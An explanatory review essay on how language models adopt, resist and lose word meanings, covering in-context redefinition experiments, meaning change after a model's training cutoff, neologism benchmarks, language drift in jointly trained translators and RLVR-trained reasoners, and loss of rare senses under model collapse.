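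Stating the layout helped a lot. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some of the open models scored above 75% on the small grid, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash scored close to 100%. When given only the walks, GPT-5 and the Gemini models did fairly well on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The comparison suggests that much of the gap between the two weekday studies could come from the difference between giving a rule and giving examples. The evidence is indirect because it concerns how well models use a layout, and the words had no strong order of their own that could interfere with the new one.

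In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in Gemma 2 27B. Changes in the shape of the model's representations correlated with better predictions on grid walks but not on question-and-answer examples.

Even a new order that a model represents well may be harder to use than the old one. David and Fomin asked models which day came one to six steps after a given day. Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B were always right about the next day in the new order. Across all six distances, though, their direct answers were only 57% and 44% accurate, compared with nearly 100% for the usual week. When prompted to write out each step, they reached 100% and 99% in the new order.

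### One sentence can undo a definition

In the experiments discussed so far, nothing after the definition conflicted with it. In real documents, though, a redefined word may appear later in its ordinary sense. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested this with one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using all 870 ordered pairs of 30 common words.

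In the running example, the prompt redefines "letter" to mean "mouse", and the model then completes "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all the pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

They then inserted a single sentence between the definition and the test, without saying that it had anything to do with the definition. The effect depended on which word the sentence used and how. These are simplified examples:

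| Sentence inserted after "letter" is redefined as "mouse" | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs" (supports the new meaning) | almost none |
| "The letter came in the post" (uses "letter" in its old sense) | "letter" becomes less probable, with no matching rise for "mouse" |
| "The mouse eats crumbs" (uses the ordinary word for the animal) | the preference flips back to "mouse" |
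| "The mouse came in the post" (suggests the opposite swap) | the preference flips back to "mouse" |

When the prompt didn't redefine the word, the same kinds of sentence changed the probabilities very little, so the reversals depended on how the sentence related to the definition. Goworek and Dubossarsky found the same overall pattern with four other wordings of the instruction, on a smaller set of 56 pairs.

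The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the test. The instruction tells the model how to read "letter", but the task measures whether the model writes it. Someone told to read "letter" as "mouse" could still reasonably write "mouse" when completing a sentence about a cat. The 59% may partly reflect the model's guess about what the instruction was for, and the inserted sentence may have changed that guess without changing what "letter" meant to the model. The study measured only output probabilities, so it can't show whether the guess or the meaning changed, or rule out a simpler tendency to repeat recent words.

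A flip is also not always a mistake. If someone writing casually gives a word an odd definition and then uses it in the ordinary way, they may have dropped the definition. In a contract, the definition should still apply even if the drafter slips. To handle both cases correctly, a model has to judge how binding a definition is.

### A definition the model should ignore

In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) tested that judgement in translation from Mandarin to English. They gave 150 familiar nouns new meanings, such as making *mǎnóng*, which normally means "programmer", mean "apple". They then had nine models translate sentences containing the nouns, and recorded which meaning appeared in each translation.

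When the new meaning came from a different category than the familiar one, as when "programmer" meant "apple", models used the new meaning in 75.07% of translations and the familiar one in 19.01%. They used the new meaning in 85.86% of translations when the sentence suited it, such as a question about ripeness, and in 64.29% when the sentence suited the familiar one. In a second experiment, both meanings came from the same category, so both fitted the sentence. Models still used the new meaning in 79.58% of translations, so they weren't using it only to make sense of sentences that would otherwise be nonsensical.

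Models used the new meaning less often for common words than for rare ones. In the first experiment, they used it for 70.92% of the most frequent nouns and 78.97% of the least frequent. This agrees with Wang's finding about strong associations, though frequency in a collection of Chinese texts is only a rough guide to what each model learned.

How the prompt introduced the definition also mattered:

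| How the prompt introduced the definition | New meaning used |
|---|---|
| use it even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84.46% |
| a plain dictionary entry | 81.96% |
| a rule of a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.52% |
| a rule of a language game | 71.72% |
| ignore any new rule | 59.70% |

Even when the prompt said to ignore new rules, seven of the nine models used the new meaning more than half the time. Changing "means" to "may mean" lowered overall use of the new meaning to 57.34% and made the models rely more on whether it suited the sentence. Repeating the definition up to five times in the same place did not increase use of the new meaning, but putting one copy before the task and another after the sentence raised it to 86.56%.

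In each model family, the larger model used the new meaning more often. This counts as being better at accepting corrections only when the model should accept them.

Turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, had opposite effects in different models. When instructed to ignore the rule, GPT-5.5 used the new meaning in 29.08% of translations without reasoning and in none with it. With reasoning on, it still used the new meaning almost every time under the other four framings. Across all five framings, reasoning raised use of the new meaning from 56.68% to 98.63% in Qwen3-8B and from 88.43% to 99.55% in Qwen3-32B, so both models used it almost regardless of the instruction. The study doesn't show why the effects differed, because the models also differed in how they reasoned and how much text they could write while doing so. GPT-5.5's results do show that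 a model can read a definition and still set it aside when instructed to.

### Replaced, suppressed or still competing?

Wang's results show that the new meaning does not replace the old one, at least in the models tested. "Doctor" was harder to redefine than "class", and the strength of its link to "hospital" affected how hard it was.

A patching experiment by David and Fomin also counts against replacement. In a prompt that gave the days of the week a new order, they replaced the model's state at the day named in the question with its state for another day, such as Friday. Gemma-31B answered with the day after Friday in the new order every time. In a prompt with the ordinary week, the same change made it answer Saturday. One explanation is that the state at the word mainly identifies the day, and the model applies the order given elsewhere in the prompt. But David and Fomin only copied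 states between prompts with the same order, so the states may have carried some of that order. Copying Friday's state from a prompt with the ordinary week into one with a new order would be a better test.

Suppression better describes the large models, but only at the end of the prompt, where the score for the usual week was close to zero. Even there, the suppression may be incomplete. Llama represented the old and new weeks in different directions at the same time, and if the old order remained only in minor directions, it would barely affect a correlation over all the distances.

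Most of the evidence fits the idea that a word's old and new meanings compete. Strong existing associations make a new meaning harder to adopt, an ordinary sentence can lead the model back to the old one, and a definition has some influence even when the model should ignore it. The new meaning is more likely to prevail when the rule is explicit and the model is capable. The model still has to keep the old meaning in some form, because it needs to connect doctors with hospitals as soon as the glossary no longer applies.

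A concept's reliability depends on whether the model uses the right meaning wherever it should. If interference from the old meaning reduces the new meaning's lead by two points, the answer stays the same when the lead would otherwise have been sixteen points, but changes when it would have been only one.

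## What happens when people change how they use a word after training?

Someone who redefines a word in a prompt tells the model the new meaning, but usually nobody tells it when a community starts using a word differently. If the change comes after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, the model keeps using the word in the old way, because nothing people write after that date changes its parameters.

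Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) made the effect easy to see in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on English text from 1700 to 1913. When they asked it what "coach" means, it described a covered two-wheeled vehicle drawn by two horses.

The example also shows that a model's answers don't always match usage in the last year of its training data. People were already calling railway carriages coaches before 1913, and the model used the word that way when it defined "train". When asked about "matches", it described the act of matching and left out the matches people strike, which also existed by then. Most of its training text comes from the nineteenth century, so older uses may outweigh later ones. Luo and colleagues call these answers a preliminary exploration, since a different prompt might bring out a different sense.

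Text from after a model's cutoff date can also end up in its training data. The same model dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, probably because its training text included a late volume of a government serial that began in 1882.

### Three kinds of change

Words can gain or lose senses, and a sense can broaden, narrow, split or merge with another. Aloraini and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *The BD-LSC Dataset*, give the example of "gay", which once meant "joyful". By the middle of the twentieth century it increasingly meant "homosexual", and both meanings coexisted for decades before the newer one became dominant. Alrefaie, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of meaning through time*, review two proposed statistical laws, that frequent words change meaning more slowly and that words with several meanings change faster.

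For a model, it matters whether a change affects the link between a word and a concept or the concept itself:

| Change | Example | What is out of date | Reliability test most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| New word for a familiar concept | Korean *hokangseu*, from "hotel" and "vacance": a holiday spent at a hotel near home | the link, which is missing | consistency |
| Old word with a new sense | Chinese for "fish farming", now also used for keeping several romantic prospects at once | the link, which leads only to the old concept | correctability |
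| Unchanged word whose referents have changed | "train" | the concept | fit |

A model that has never seen *hokangseu* may still correctly answer questions about hotel holidays that don't use the word. In that case, its concept is sound, but its answers depend on the wording. "Fish farming" has gained a romantic sense, which the model has to learn while still understanding the phrase in articles about carp.

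The word "train" means much the same as it did in 1913, but Luo and colleagues' model predicts that trains travel at 20 to 40 miles an hour, and some now run at more than 180. That prediction would be wrong even if everyone who uses the word agreed on its definition.

Real changes can combine these. When astronomers redefined "planet", the word stayed and Pluto stayed the same, but the boundary of the concept moved.

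### A pull between the word and its sentence

In *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements*, Periti, Cassotti and colleagues (2024) offer an account of what happens inside a model when an old word has a new sense. Normally, what the model has learned about a word fits the sentence around it. When usage has changed, the word is used in a sense that the model has never linked to it, so the learned meaning and the surrounding sentence pull the word's hidden state in different directions.

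To measure how much a word's stored meaning affects its vector, the team imitated semantic change by swapping words. In "The cat was purring loudly", they replaced "cat" with "chair" and measured the distance between the two vectors at that position (1 minus their cosine). If the rest of the sentence alone determined the vector, the distance would be close to 0. The more the model relies on what it has stored about chairs, the larger the distance. The team used synonyms to imitate no change in meaning, antonyms to imitate a change to the opposite meaning, and random words to imitate an entirely new sense.

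The team ran about 4,650 sentences through three BERT-type models, which are small networks that learn by filling in blanks. They scaled the distances so that 1 was the average for a separate set of random replacements. For nouns, adjectives and adverbs, synonyms and antonyms started at about 0.6 to 0.8 in the first layer and fell to between 0.5 and 0.6 in later ones, so the rest of the sentence gradually moved them closer to the original word. Random words stayed at about 1 throughout. This is partly a result of the scaling, which sets them to about 1 in every layer, but the team reports that the conclusions held when they used a made-up token as the baseline instead.

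The team also put random replacements into one of two collections of text to imitate words whose use had changed between two periods. Comparing each word's average vector in the two collections revealed the change from the third layer onwards. Sorting the vectors into clusters, which should correspond to senses, did not reliably reveal it. BERT's vectors seem to reflect that a word is out of place without separately representing its new sense.

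Real changes are usually less drastic than a random swap, since the new sense often grows out of the old one, as it did with "surfing" the web. The models tested are also old. Llama 2 was already much better than BERT at suggesting substitutes that suited the changed sentences, and the experiments on redefined weekdays found that large recent models can use the meaning given in the context instead of the stored one. The pull of the old sense is still a good explanation of why a familiar word is harder to update than an unknown one, which has no stored sense.

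### How many new words do current models know?

*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) collected 4,271 newly coined Korean words and phrases and dated each by its first recorded use, which made it possible to compare words from before and after each model's training cutoff. One example is *gapbunssa*, which means a sudden awkward silence and combines one syllable from each of three words. The study tested 13 proprietary models and 8 with openly available parameters, and counted a definition as correct only if a judging model rated it an exact match.

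| Task | Proprietary, before cutoff | Proprietary, after cutoff | Open, before cutoff | Open, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word, shown alone | 34.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Define it, with one example sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 15.3% |
| Choose the word that fits a gap, from four options | 91.1% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 59.8% |

Giving the proprietary models one sentence raised their score on words from after their training cutoff by about 20 points, but they still failed to give an exact definition for about two-thirds of those words.

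The 11.1% on newer words shown alone doesn't have to come from memory. A model can work out some compounds from their parts, published cutoffs are not always accurate, and people may have used a word before its first recorded appearance. There were also few words to test the newest models on, only 82 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Performance starts to fall for words that appeared well before the cutoff. In a comparison of five models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. Recent words had appeared in fewer documents, and models did better on words with more mentions. But even after allowing for mentions, scores rose by about 3.5 points for each year of a word's age. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in *KoNeoBench*, using 1,785 Korean words that entered the news between 2020 and 2024. Most of their nine models came out after most of the words did,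 so they think rarity and the cutoff both contribute to the problem. The average definition scored 5.93 out of 10 without an example and 7.18 with one, and examples also reduced the decline for newer words.

In Kim and colleagues' test, models were far better at choosing a fitting word than at defining one. They chose correctly 85.9% of the time even for words they couldn't define. Choosing correctly is weaker evidence of understanding than defining, because a model can succeed by ruling out the other options, and Kim and colleagues had replaced any that also fit the gap. In Lee and colleagues' version, the wrong options included words close to the right one in meaning or form. Models averaged 47% on that version. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached 66%, well ahead of the others, but still often confused one new word with a similar one.

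### Old words with new senses

Neither Korean benchmark covers old words with new senses, because it is hard to establish when a sense first appeared. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) includes 850 Chinese examples, such as "fish farming", but doesn't separate the results by training cutoff.

Kimi-K2.5, the best of the 18 models tested, defined 67% of the new senses, and GPT-5.1 defined 55%. When they had to pick the one sentence out of four that used the word in its new sense, they were right 98% and 96% of the time. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, defined only 19% of the new senses but picked the right sentence 91% of the time. The other three sentences always used the ordinary sense, so a model could answer correctly by picking the odd one out. As with BERT, detecting that a sentence doesn't fit the stored sense may be much easier than working out the new one.

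New senses were no harder to define than newly coined words, although the pull between old and new meanings might have made them so. GPT-5.1 defined 49% of the coined words and Kimi-K2.5 defined 66%, both slightly below their scores for new senses. Without dates, we can't tell how many of the new senses were already in the models' training data. Kim and colleagues report an error that looks more like an effect of the pull. The acronym in "TACO trade", short for "Trump always chickens out", could be mistaken for the established word "taco".

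A model can score well overall at identifying the senses of slang words but still do poorly on the less common senses. Aloraini and Batista-Navarro labelled the senses of words with both slang and standard meanings in text from three periods. GPT-4o, with a few examples in its prompt, gave the best results overall. But every system scored near 0.5 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare senses as much weight as common ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

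### What each remedy updates

An example sentence helps a model only within that prompt, and it helps most when the model already has the concept but hasn't linked the expression to it. Zhao and colleagues tested three strong models on 1,058 expressions that all three had failed to define. Given one example sentence, the models defined 37% to 50% of the expressions, and given three, they defined 53% to 67%. The researchers conclude that most of these failures occurred because the models had seen too little of the expressions in training. A language model wrote the example sentences after being shown the definitions, so they may reveal more of the meaning than everyday usage does.

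Context seems to help less when a model already learned the word in training. Kim and colleagues asked models how words were formed, for example by blending or abbreviation. Adding the correct definition raised the proprietary models' accuracy by 10.8 points for words from after their cutoff, but by 3.3 points for older words. Kim and colleagues think the models' existing analysis of familiar words is hard to correct. The two groups contain different words, which may account for some of the gap.

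Retrieval lets the model find the context itself. With web search, the share of words from after each model's cutoff that it defined exactly rose from 23% to 70% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 11% to 65% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 15% to 52% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Even with search, none of the models exactly defined nine of the 46 words that were too new for all three.

Search works best once someone has explained the word. In *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models*, Fedorova, Kutuzov and colleagues (2025) point out that dictionaries don't yet include truly new senses, so they had models write definitions from examples of the word in use. A model also has a reason to look up an unfamiliar word, but it may not know to search when a familiar term, such as "fish farming" or "train", has a new sense.

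Neither remedy changes what the model has stored. A retrieved page can correct a 1913 model's figure for the speed of trains, but the model would still have to work out what follows for journey times, timetables and the distance people can commute. If it doesn't, its answer will combine the new speed with expectations based on the old one.

Continued training changes the parameters, so it can update both the link and the concept, but it may also damage the old sense. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) includes a small test of this. Researchers trained Olmo-3-7B further on 10 billion tokens in which passages of reasoning opened with "Chicken" instead of the usual "Okay". Afterwards the model used "Chicken" in this way, but still treated it as a bird or a food when it appeared as the object of a sentence or in a definition. This suggests that a model can use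 position to distinguish two uses of a word, though the test used only 20 handwritten contexts for each setting, and an opening word carries very little meaning. A harder test would use a new sense that appears in the same positions as the old one.

Neologism learning is a narrower kind of training that adds a new word to the vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) uses it to control how a model answers. Because the rest of the network stays fixed, this method can attach a word to something the model can already represent, such as a holiday in a local hotel, but it couldn't update the model's concept of a train.

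### People's words drift too

The usual meaning of "gay" changed from "cheerful" to "homosexual" among people who could see, hear and act. Sensorimotor grounding therefore doesn't keep a word's use stable, and a change in use doesn't show that the word's users lack such grounding. People in 1960 could learn of the change only by hearing or reading how others used the word, not by seeing cheerful people. This holds regardless of whose usage determines what a word refers to.

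Perception can still help keep concepts up to date. Someone with a 1913 idea of trains could stand on a platform today and see, without being told, that it was wrong. A newspaper report or a timetable could also correct it.

Comparing people with a fixed model also mixes up grounding with continued learning, because people keep learning words throughout their lives, while the model stopped when its training ended. Someone who spent twenty years on a remote island would still have grounding outside language, but their slang would be outdated. A text-only model that trained on new writing every week might know current slang better.

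## What happens when training changes the model's own use of words?

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) showed a clear case of further training changing how a model uses a word, and tested whether pictures could prevent the change. The experiment directly tests whether something outside language can keep a word's use stable, though the networks were tiny compared with current models.

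### English in the middle

Lee and colleagues used two translation networks, one that turned French into English and a second that turned that English into German. They trained each network separately on translated TED talks, then trained the two together on picture captions that existed in all three languages. In this joint stage, the first network's reward was the log-probability that the second network assigned to the correct German caption. The second network also kept learning, so it could adapt to whatever English the first produced. The team used the English captions only to measure how far this output had moved from ordinary English, not to compute the reward.

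They compared this reward alone with two constrained versions. One added a term for fluency, which came from a language model trained on ordinary English. The other also added a term for the picture, which came from a separate network that had learned to match captions with pictures. The full reward was then

*R* = log *p*(German | English) + *β*₁ log *p*(English) + *β*₂ log *p*(picture | English),

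where "English" is the first network's message and the weights *β* set how much each constraint counts. Lee and colleagues call the last term visual grounding. It isn't sensorimotor grounding in the strict sense, because the translators never saw a picture. The pictures affected only their reward.

The scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The fluency term comes from a language model trained on Wikipedia.

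| Joint training | French to English | French to German, through English |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| second network only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| both, reward alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| both, with pictures | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| both, with fluency | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| both, with fluency and pictures | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With the reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the message began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table". The second network still produced good German from it, except that it described a black shirt instead of a black jacket.

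### How "punk" came to mean "child"

One of the networks trained on the reward alone came to use "punk" regularly to mean "child". Of the captions held back to monitor training, 35 had "child" in the English reference, and the network wrote "punk" for 15 of them. The training data never linked the two words. The second network also learned the new use and translated "punk" as "Kind", the German for "child".

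The two networks therefore still treated children as a separate class, at least well enough to produce the correct German. The first network had changed the word it used for them. Lee and colleagues didn't examine the hidden states, so we can't tell whether its internal concept of a child also changed.

The fluency term made such swaps less common but did not eliminate them. It scores the English message without reference to the French sentence, and "a punk is sitting on a rock" is about as good English as "a child is sitting on a rock". If the second network learns to turn "punk" into "Kind" (German for "child"), both parts of the reward stay high. Any two words that fit the same sentences could be swapped this way, so a text can stay fluent even when its words have changed meaning.

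Lee and colleagues also measured how often the network used the same words as the English reference. Adding the fluency term raised the rate for words such as "the" and "a" from 57% to 72%, but barely changed it for nouns (38% to 39%) or verbs (17% to 18%), and lowered it for adjectives from 32% to 21%. Adding the pictures raised the rate to 43% for nouns, 26% for verbs and 33% for adjectives. A picture of a child matches "child" better than "punk", so replacing "child" with "punk" now lowers the network's reward. With both the fluency term and the pictures, they saw no swaps of this kind.

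The pictures raised the English score by only 1.1 to 2.0 points, depending on which language model supplied the fluency term. The team ran each condition three times, and in some conditions the scores varied between runs by almost that much. The differences were statistically significant, but the test compared sentences from one typical run per condition, so it doesn't rule out chance variation between runs. Pictures did help in all five comparisons, including the one with no fluency term, which is more reassuring.

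Training the fluency term's language model on picture captions instead of Wikipedia helped more than adding pictures did. The English score reached 25.1 with captions and no pictures, compared with 23.7 with Wikipedia and pictures together. People wrote those captions while looking at pictures, and the picture-matching network had also learned from people's captions. Both methods therefore kept the English closer to ordinary use through a fixed record of how people describe what they see. Pictures also reveal only visible differences, so few would have shown it if training had swapped "aunt" and "mother".

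### Networks that see and still drift

A year later, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied networks that did see pictures. A speaker network described one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener network had to pick the right one. Both received a reward when the listener succeeded. The team distinguished three kinds of drift:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | How they measured it |
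|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | the message is not fluent or grammatical | "it is camping camping" | its probability under a language model |
| Semantic | the words don't fit the picture | "the tent is in the tree", for a tent on the ground | its probability under a captioning model, given the picture |
| Pragmatic | the listener takes a message to mean something a person wouldn't | "Mike has a hat", when he has one in both scenes | how much better the trained listener does than people |

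"Punk" is an example of semantic drift. The example of Mike's hat is stranger, because the sentence is good English and true of the picture. People who read it could only guess which scene it described, yet the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had gained an extra meaning for the two networks, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

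Researchers tested whether pragmatic drift could happen without the other kinds by letting the speaker choose only from captions that people had written for the picture, so every message was fluent and accurate. When joint training left the networks' vision unchanged, people picked the right scene 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When training also changed how both networks processed pictures, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In the extreme case, where the networks invented a code from scratch, the listener scored 98% and people did no better than a coin toss.

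These networks had simple sensorimotor grounding, since their messages depended on visual input. This did not keep their words close to people's, because the listener changed along with the speaker. Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a listener trained on human captions and then kept fixed. With this listener, people's success rose from 81% to 86% for one type of speaker and from 69% to 75% for another, hardly changed for a third and fell from 71% to 68% for a fourth. A fixed listener didn't always help, but the stronger results in both experiments came when something that didn't adapt to the speaker judged the words.

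### Rewarding only the right answer

Current reasoning models write out a chain of steps, or trace, before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, in which a program checks the final answer against a known one. In the simplest version, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In the preprint *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) examine how this training affects the language of the trace.

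They define drift as the distance between what people would write and what the model writes. For a problem *x*, let *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the probability that a person would write the trace *z* and the answer *y*, and let *π*(*z*, *y* | *x*) be the model's probability for the same text. The drift is

LD(*π*) = E*ₓ* [ Σ *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) ln( *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / *π*(*z*, *y* | *x*) ) ],

where the sum runs over all traces and answers, and E*ₓ* is the average over problems. If people would write a certain solution 10% of the time and the model would too, that solution adds nothing to the drift. If the model's probability is only 0.1%, the solution adds 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. As the model's probability approaches zero, the drift grows without limit. Nobody knows the true *P*, so this is a definition to reason with and not something researchers can compute.

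The expected reward, by contrast, is

*R*(*π*) = E [ Σ*_z* *π*(*z* | *x*) *π*(*y* | *x*, *z*) ],

where *y* is now the known answer and the average is over problems. The sum adds up every trace that could lead to the answer, so a lucid solution and a string of nonsense are worth the same if both end in the right number.

The first theorem follows from this. The proof uses an imaginary model that, for each problem, always writes the trace people would be least likely to write and then gives the best answer. If the original model is mixed with this one and the imaginary model's share is increased step by step, the expected reward never falls. But the probability of everything else people might write shrinks towards zero, so the drift eventually exceeds any limit.

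Imitation training, which developers call supervised fine-tuning, uses complete worked solutions as examples. It lowers the cross-entropy,

−Σ *D*(*z*, *y* | *x*) ln *π*(*z*, *y* | *x*),

where *D* is the distribution that the examples come from. This time the trace *z* is part of what the model has to predict. If the model gave a near-zero probability to a solution that *D* contains, that term would become very large, and the total would rise. A model whose cross-entropy never rises above its starting value therefore has to keep some probability on everything in *D*. Sullivan and Koller assume that *D* gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, and from this they prove that drift under imitation has a finite ceiling.

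The ceiling may be very high, depending on the examples. A model trained to imitate texts that always used "punk" for "child" would learn that use. The first theorem also defines training very broadly, as any sequence of models whose reward never falls, even if it includes jumps that no real algorithm would make. Sullivan and Koller say that a particular run of imitation training could drift further than a run of reward training.

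Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. But drift can be large even when words keep their meaning. People sometimes get a problem wrong, so *P* gives their wrong answers some probability. A model that was never wrong would give those answers a probability of zero, and its drift would be infinite even if every word in its traces kept its ordinary meaning. They reply that on a problem too hard for people, a human-like trace would lead to a wrong answer, so a model that wrote one and still answered correctly would have to be reading it in a new way. But the model could instead write a better trace in ordinary words.

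In practice, constraints on language can improve results. In the translation game, the fluency and picture terms raised the German score from 24.5 to 27.9. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best reward any model could reach. Real training usually stops well short of that.

### One model that barely drifted

Sullivan and Koller then trained three small models on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, five times each with reward and five times each by imitation. To measure drift indirectly, they cut each trace off at ten points, from before its first word to nine-tenths of the way through, and had three other small models guess the answer it was leading to without seeing the problem. They treated more accurate guesses as a sign that the trace was more legible.

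| Model | Right answers before training | After reward training | After imitation | Legibility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The legibility gap is the sum of the differences between the two kinds of training over all the cuts, and a negative value means reward-trained traces were harder to follow. The gaps for Llama and Gemma hardly changed when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy, so the models' maths ability alone does not explain them.

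Qwen barely drifted. It could already solve many of the problems before training, but after answering it went on to write new questions, and the scoring program counted the last answer it found. About two-thirds of its improvement on that score came from learning to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a model has to find a new way of reasoning, and not when training only brings out what the model can already do. This is plausible, but Qwen is the only exception among the three models, which also differ in size, developer and training data.

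The researchers also had separately trained copies of each model read one another's traces. Reward-trained copies of Llama and Gemma followed each other's traces less well than imitation-trained copies did, so the traces do not seem to have all moved towards a shared, more efficient language. For Qwen, the reward-trained copies followed each other's traces better.

Legibility is an indirect measure of drift, and an even more indirect measure of word meaning. A trace can be hard to follow because it skips steps, repeats itself or contains mistakes, even if every word has its usual sense. The comparison also leaves out the models before training. Imitation training used clean worked solutions, so some of the gap may be because imitation made traces clearer, rather than because reward made them worse.

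A few of the published traces look like changes in meaning. In one problem, a man takes a dog to a groomer who charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. The trace from the reward-trained Llama lists the total cost of the dog as $100, then correctly gives the cost of the grooming as $70. Another trace subtracts 2 from 25 but writes it as "2 - 25 = 23". These are single examples that the researchers picked out, and a weak model also makes ordinary mistakes. A count like the 15 captions out of 35 for "punk" would be better evidence that a word has gained a new use.

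Sullivan and Koller plan to add more datasets and haven't yet tested the link between reward and limits on drift. Others have reported much stranger traces from large models, and those may not behave like the ones Sullivan and Koller studied.

### Does checking the answer leave the words in between unanchored?

The correct answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on how the model uses words. One might infer that checking the answer ties it to something outside language but leaves all the words before it free to drift. In the translation game, the reward similarly depended on the correct German sentence at the end, and the score for the intermediate English fell by 15 points.

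The inference describes the reward correctly, but it is too strong as a prediction of what happens to the words, because the model still uses the words in the middle to reach its answer. Sullivan and Koller replaced each model's trace with one of similar length that the model had written for another problem. In the reward-trained models, the probability of the original answer fell by an average of 0.34 to 0.92, depending on the model and the run. The answers therefore depended on what the traces contained, and a trace had to contain the right information to earn the reward, though the wording could vary. In the grooming problem, the model needed $100, 30% and $70, but it didn't need "grooming" rather than "dog".

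Earlier training also helps keep words close to their ordinary meanings. When reward training begins, the model writes and reads its own trace with parameters learned from ordinary English. To use "punk" for "child", it has to change both how it writes the word and how it reads it, which brings no benefit unless the new use helps with the task. Sullivan and Koller cite research suggesting that reward training tends to find solutions close to the original model, and Qwen's results fit this. So the words in the trace start with their ordinary meanings, though nothing in the reward restores those meanings once they change.

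A fact from outside language can also help keep the middle words from drifting if the check applies to them directly, as the picture term did. But the caption-trained language model and imitation training both limit drift using only text that people wrote, so the check doesn't have to come from outside language.

### When models learn from models

When one model's output is used to train the next, the changes from each round of training can build up. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which rare content disappears, and a late stage, in which the output becomes narrow and uniform. Rare meanings of words are therefore at risk in the early stage.

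Rare senses of a word can disappear by chance alone when each model is trained on text written by the previous one. Suppose a body of text uses "crane" 300 times, and 1% of those uses mean stretching one's neck. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes a new text with 300 uses of the word. The chance that none of them has the rare sense is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the new text contains only one such use, the chance of losing the sense in the next round is about 37%. Once the sense is gone, models trained only on this text cannot recover it. The word remains common, so a count of words would not reveal the loss.

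Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured this kind of loss for words. One experiment used a very simple model that predicts each word from the two before it, starting from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Another used OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, on text from Wikipedia. Each generation learned from the previous generation's output, mixed with varying amounts of fresh human text:

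| Fresh human text | Rare words left, simple model (12 generations) | Rare words left, OPT-125m (10 generations) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

For the simple model, random sampling predicted the losses almost exactly. OPT-125m kept more because Le started each generation from the original pretrained parameters, which probably helped it retain rare words.

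Larger models lose rare forms too. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, over ten generations. In Llama 2, the rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Irregular verb forms fell by 43%. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" was still in use in the tenth. Constructions that depend on the speaker's purpose, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared around the fourth generation on average, and purely grammatical ones around the ninth.

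Neither study counted word senses. The claim that rare senses follow the same pattern is an inference from the mathematics of sampling and from what happens to rare words and forms.

### What fresh text and outside checks can save

Adding fresh human text stopped the decline in Le's experiments, but the number of rare words settled below where it started. Keeping all the earlier text, including the original human text, preserved every rare word. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows that, in simple word-count models that start from a fixed human text, replacing a smaller share of the text each round slows the loss but doesn't change where it ends. Real developers keep old text and add new, so their models should lose less than a closed loop. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, according to later analyses, the severity of collapse depends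 on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

Old text can preserve a rare sense, but it can't supply a new one or correct one that has changed. Le separates these problems with a formula for the share *q* of items that generation *t* + 1 holds correctly:

*qₜ₊₁* = *φ* + (1 − *φ*) *σ* (1 − *u*) *qₜ*.

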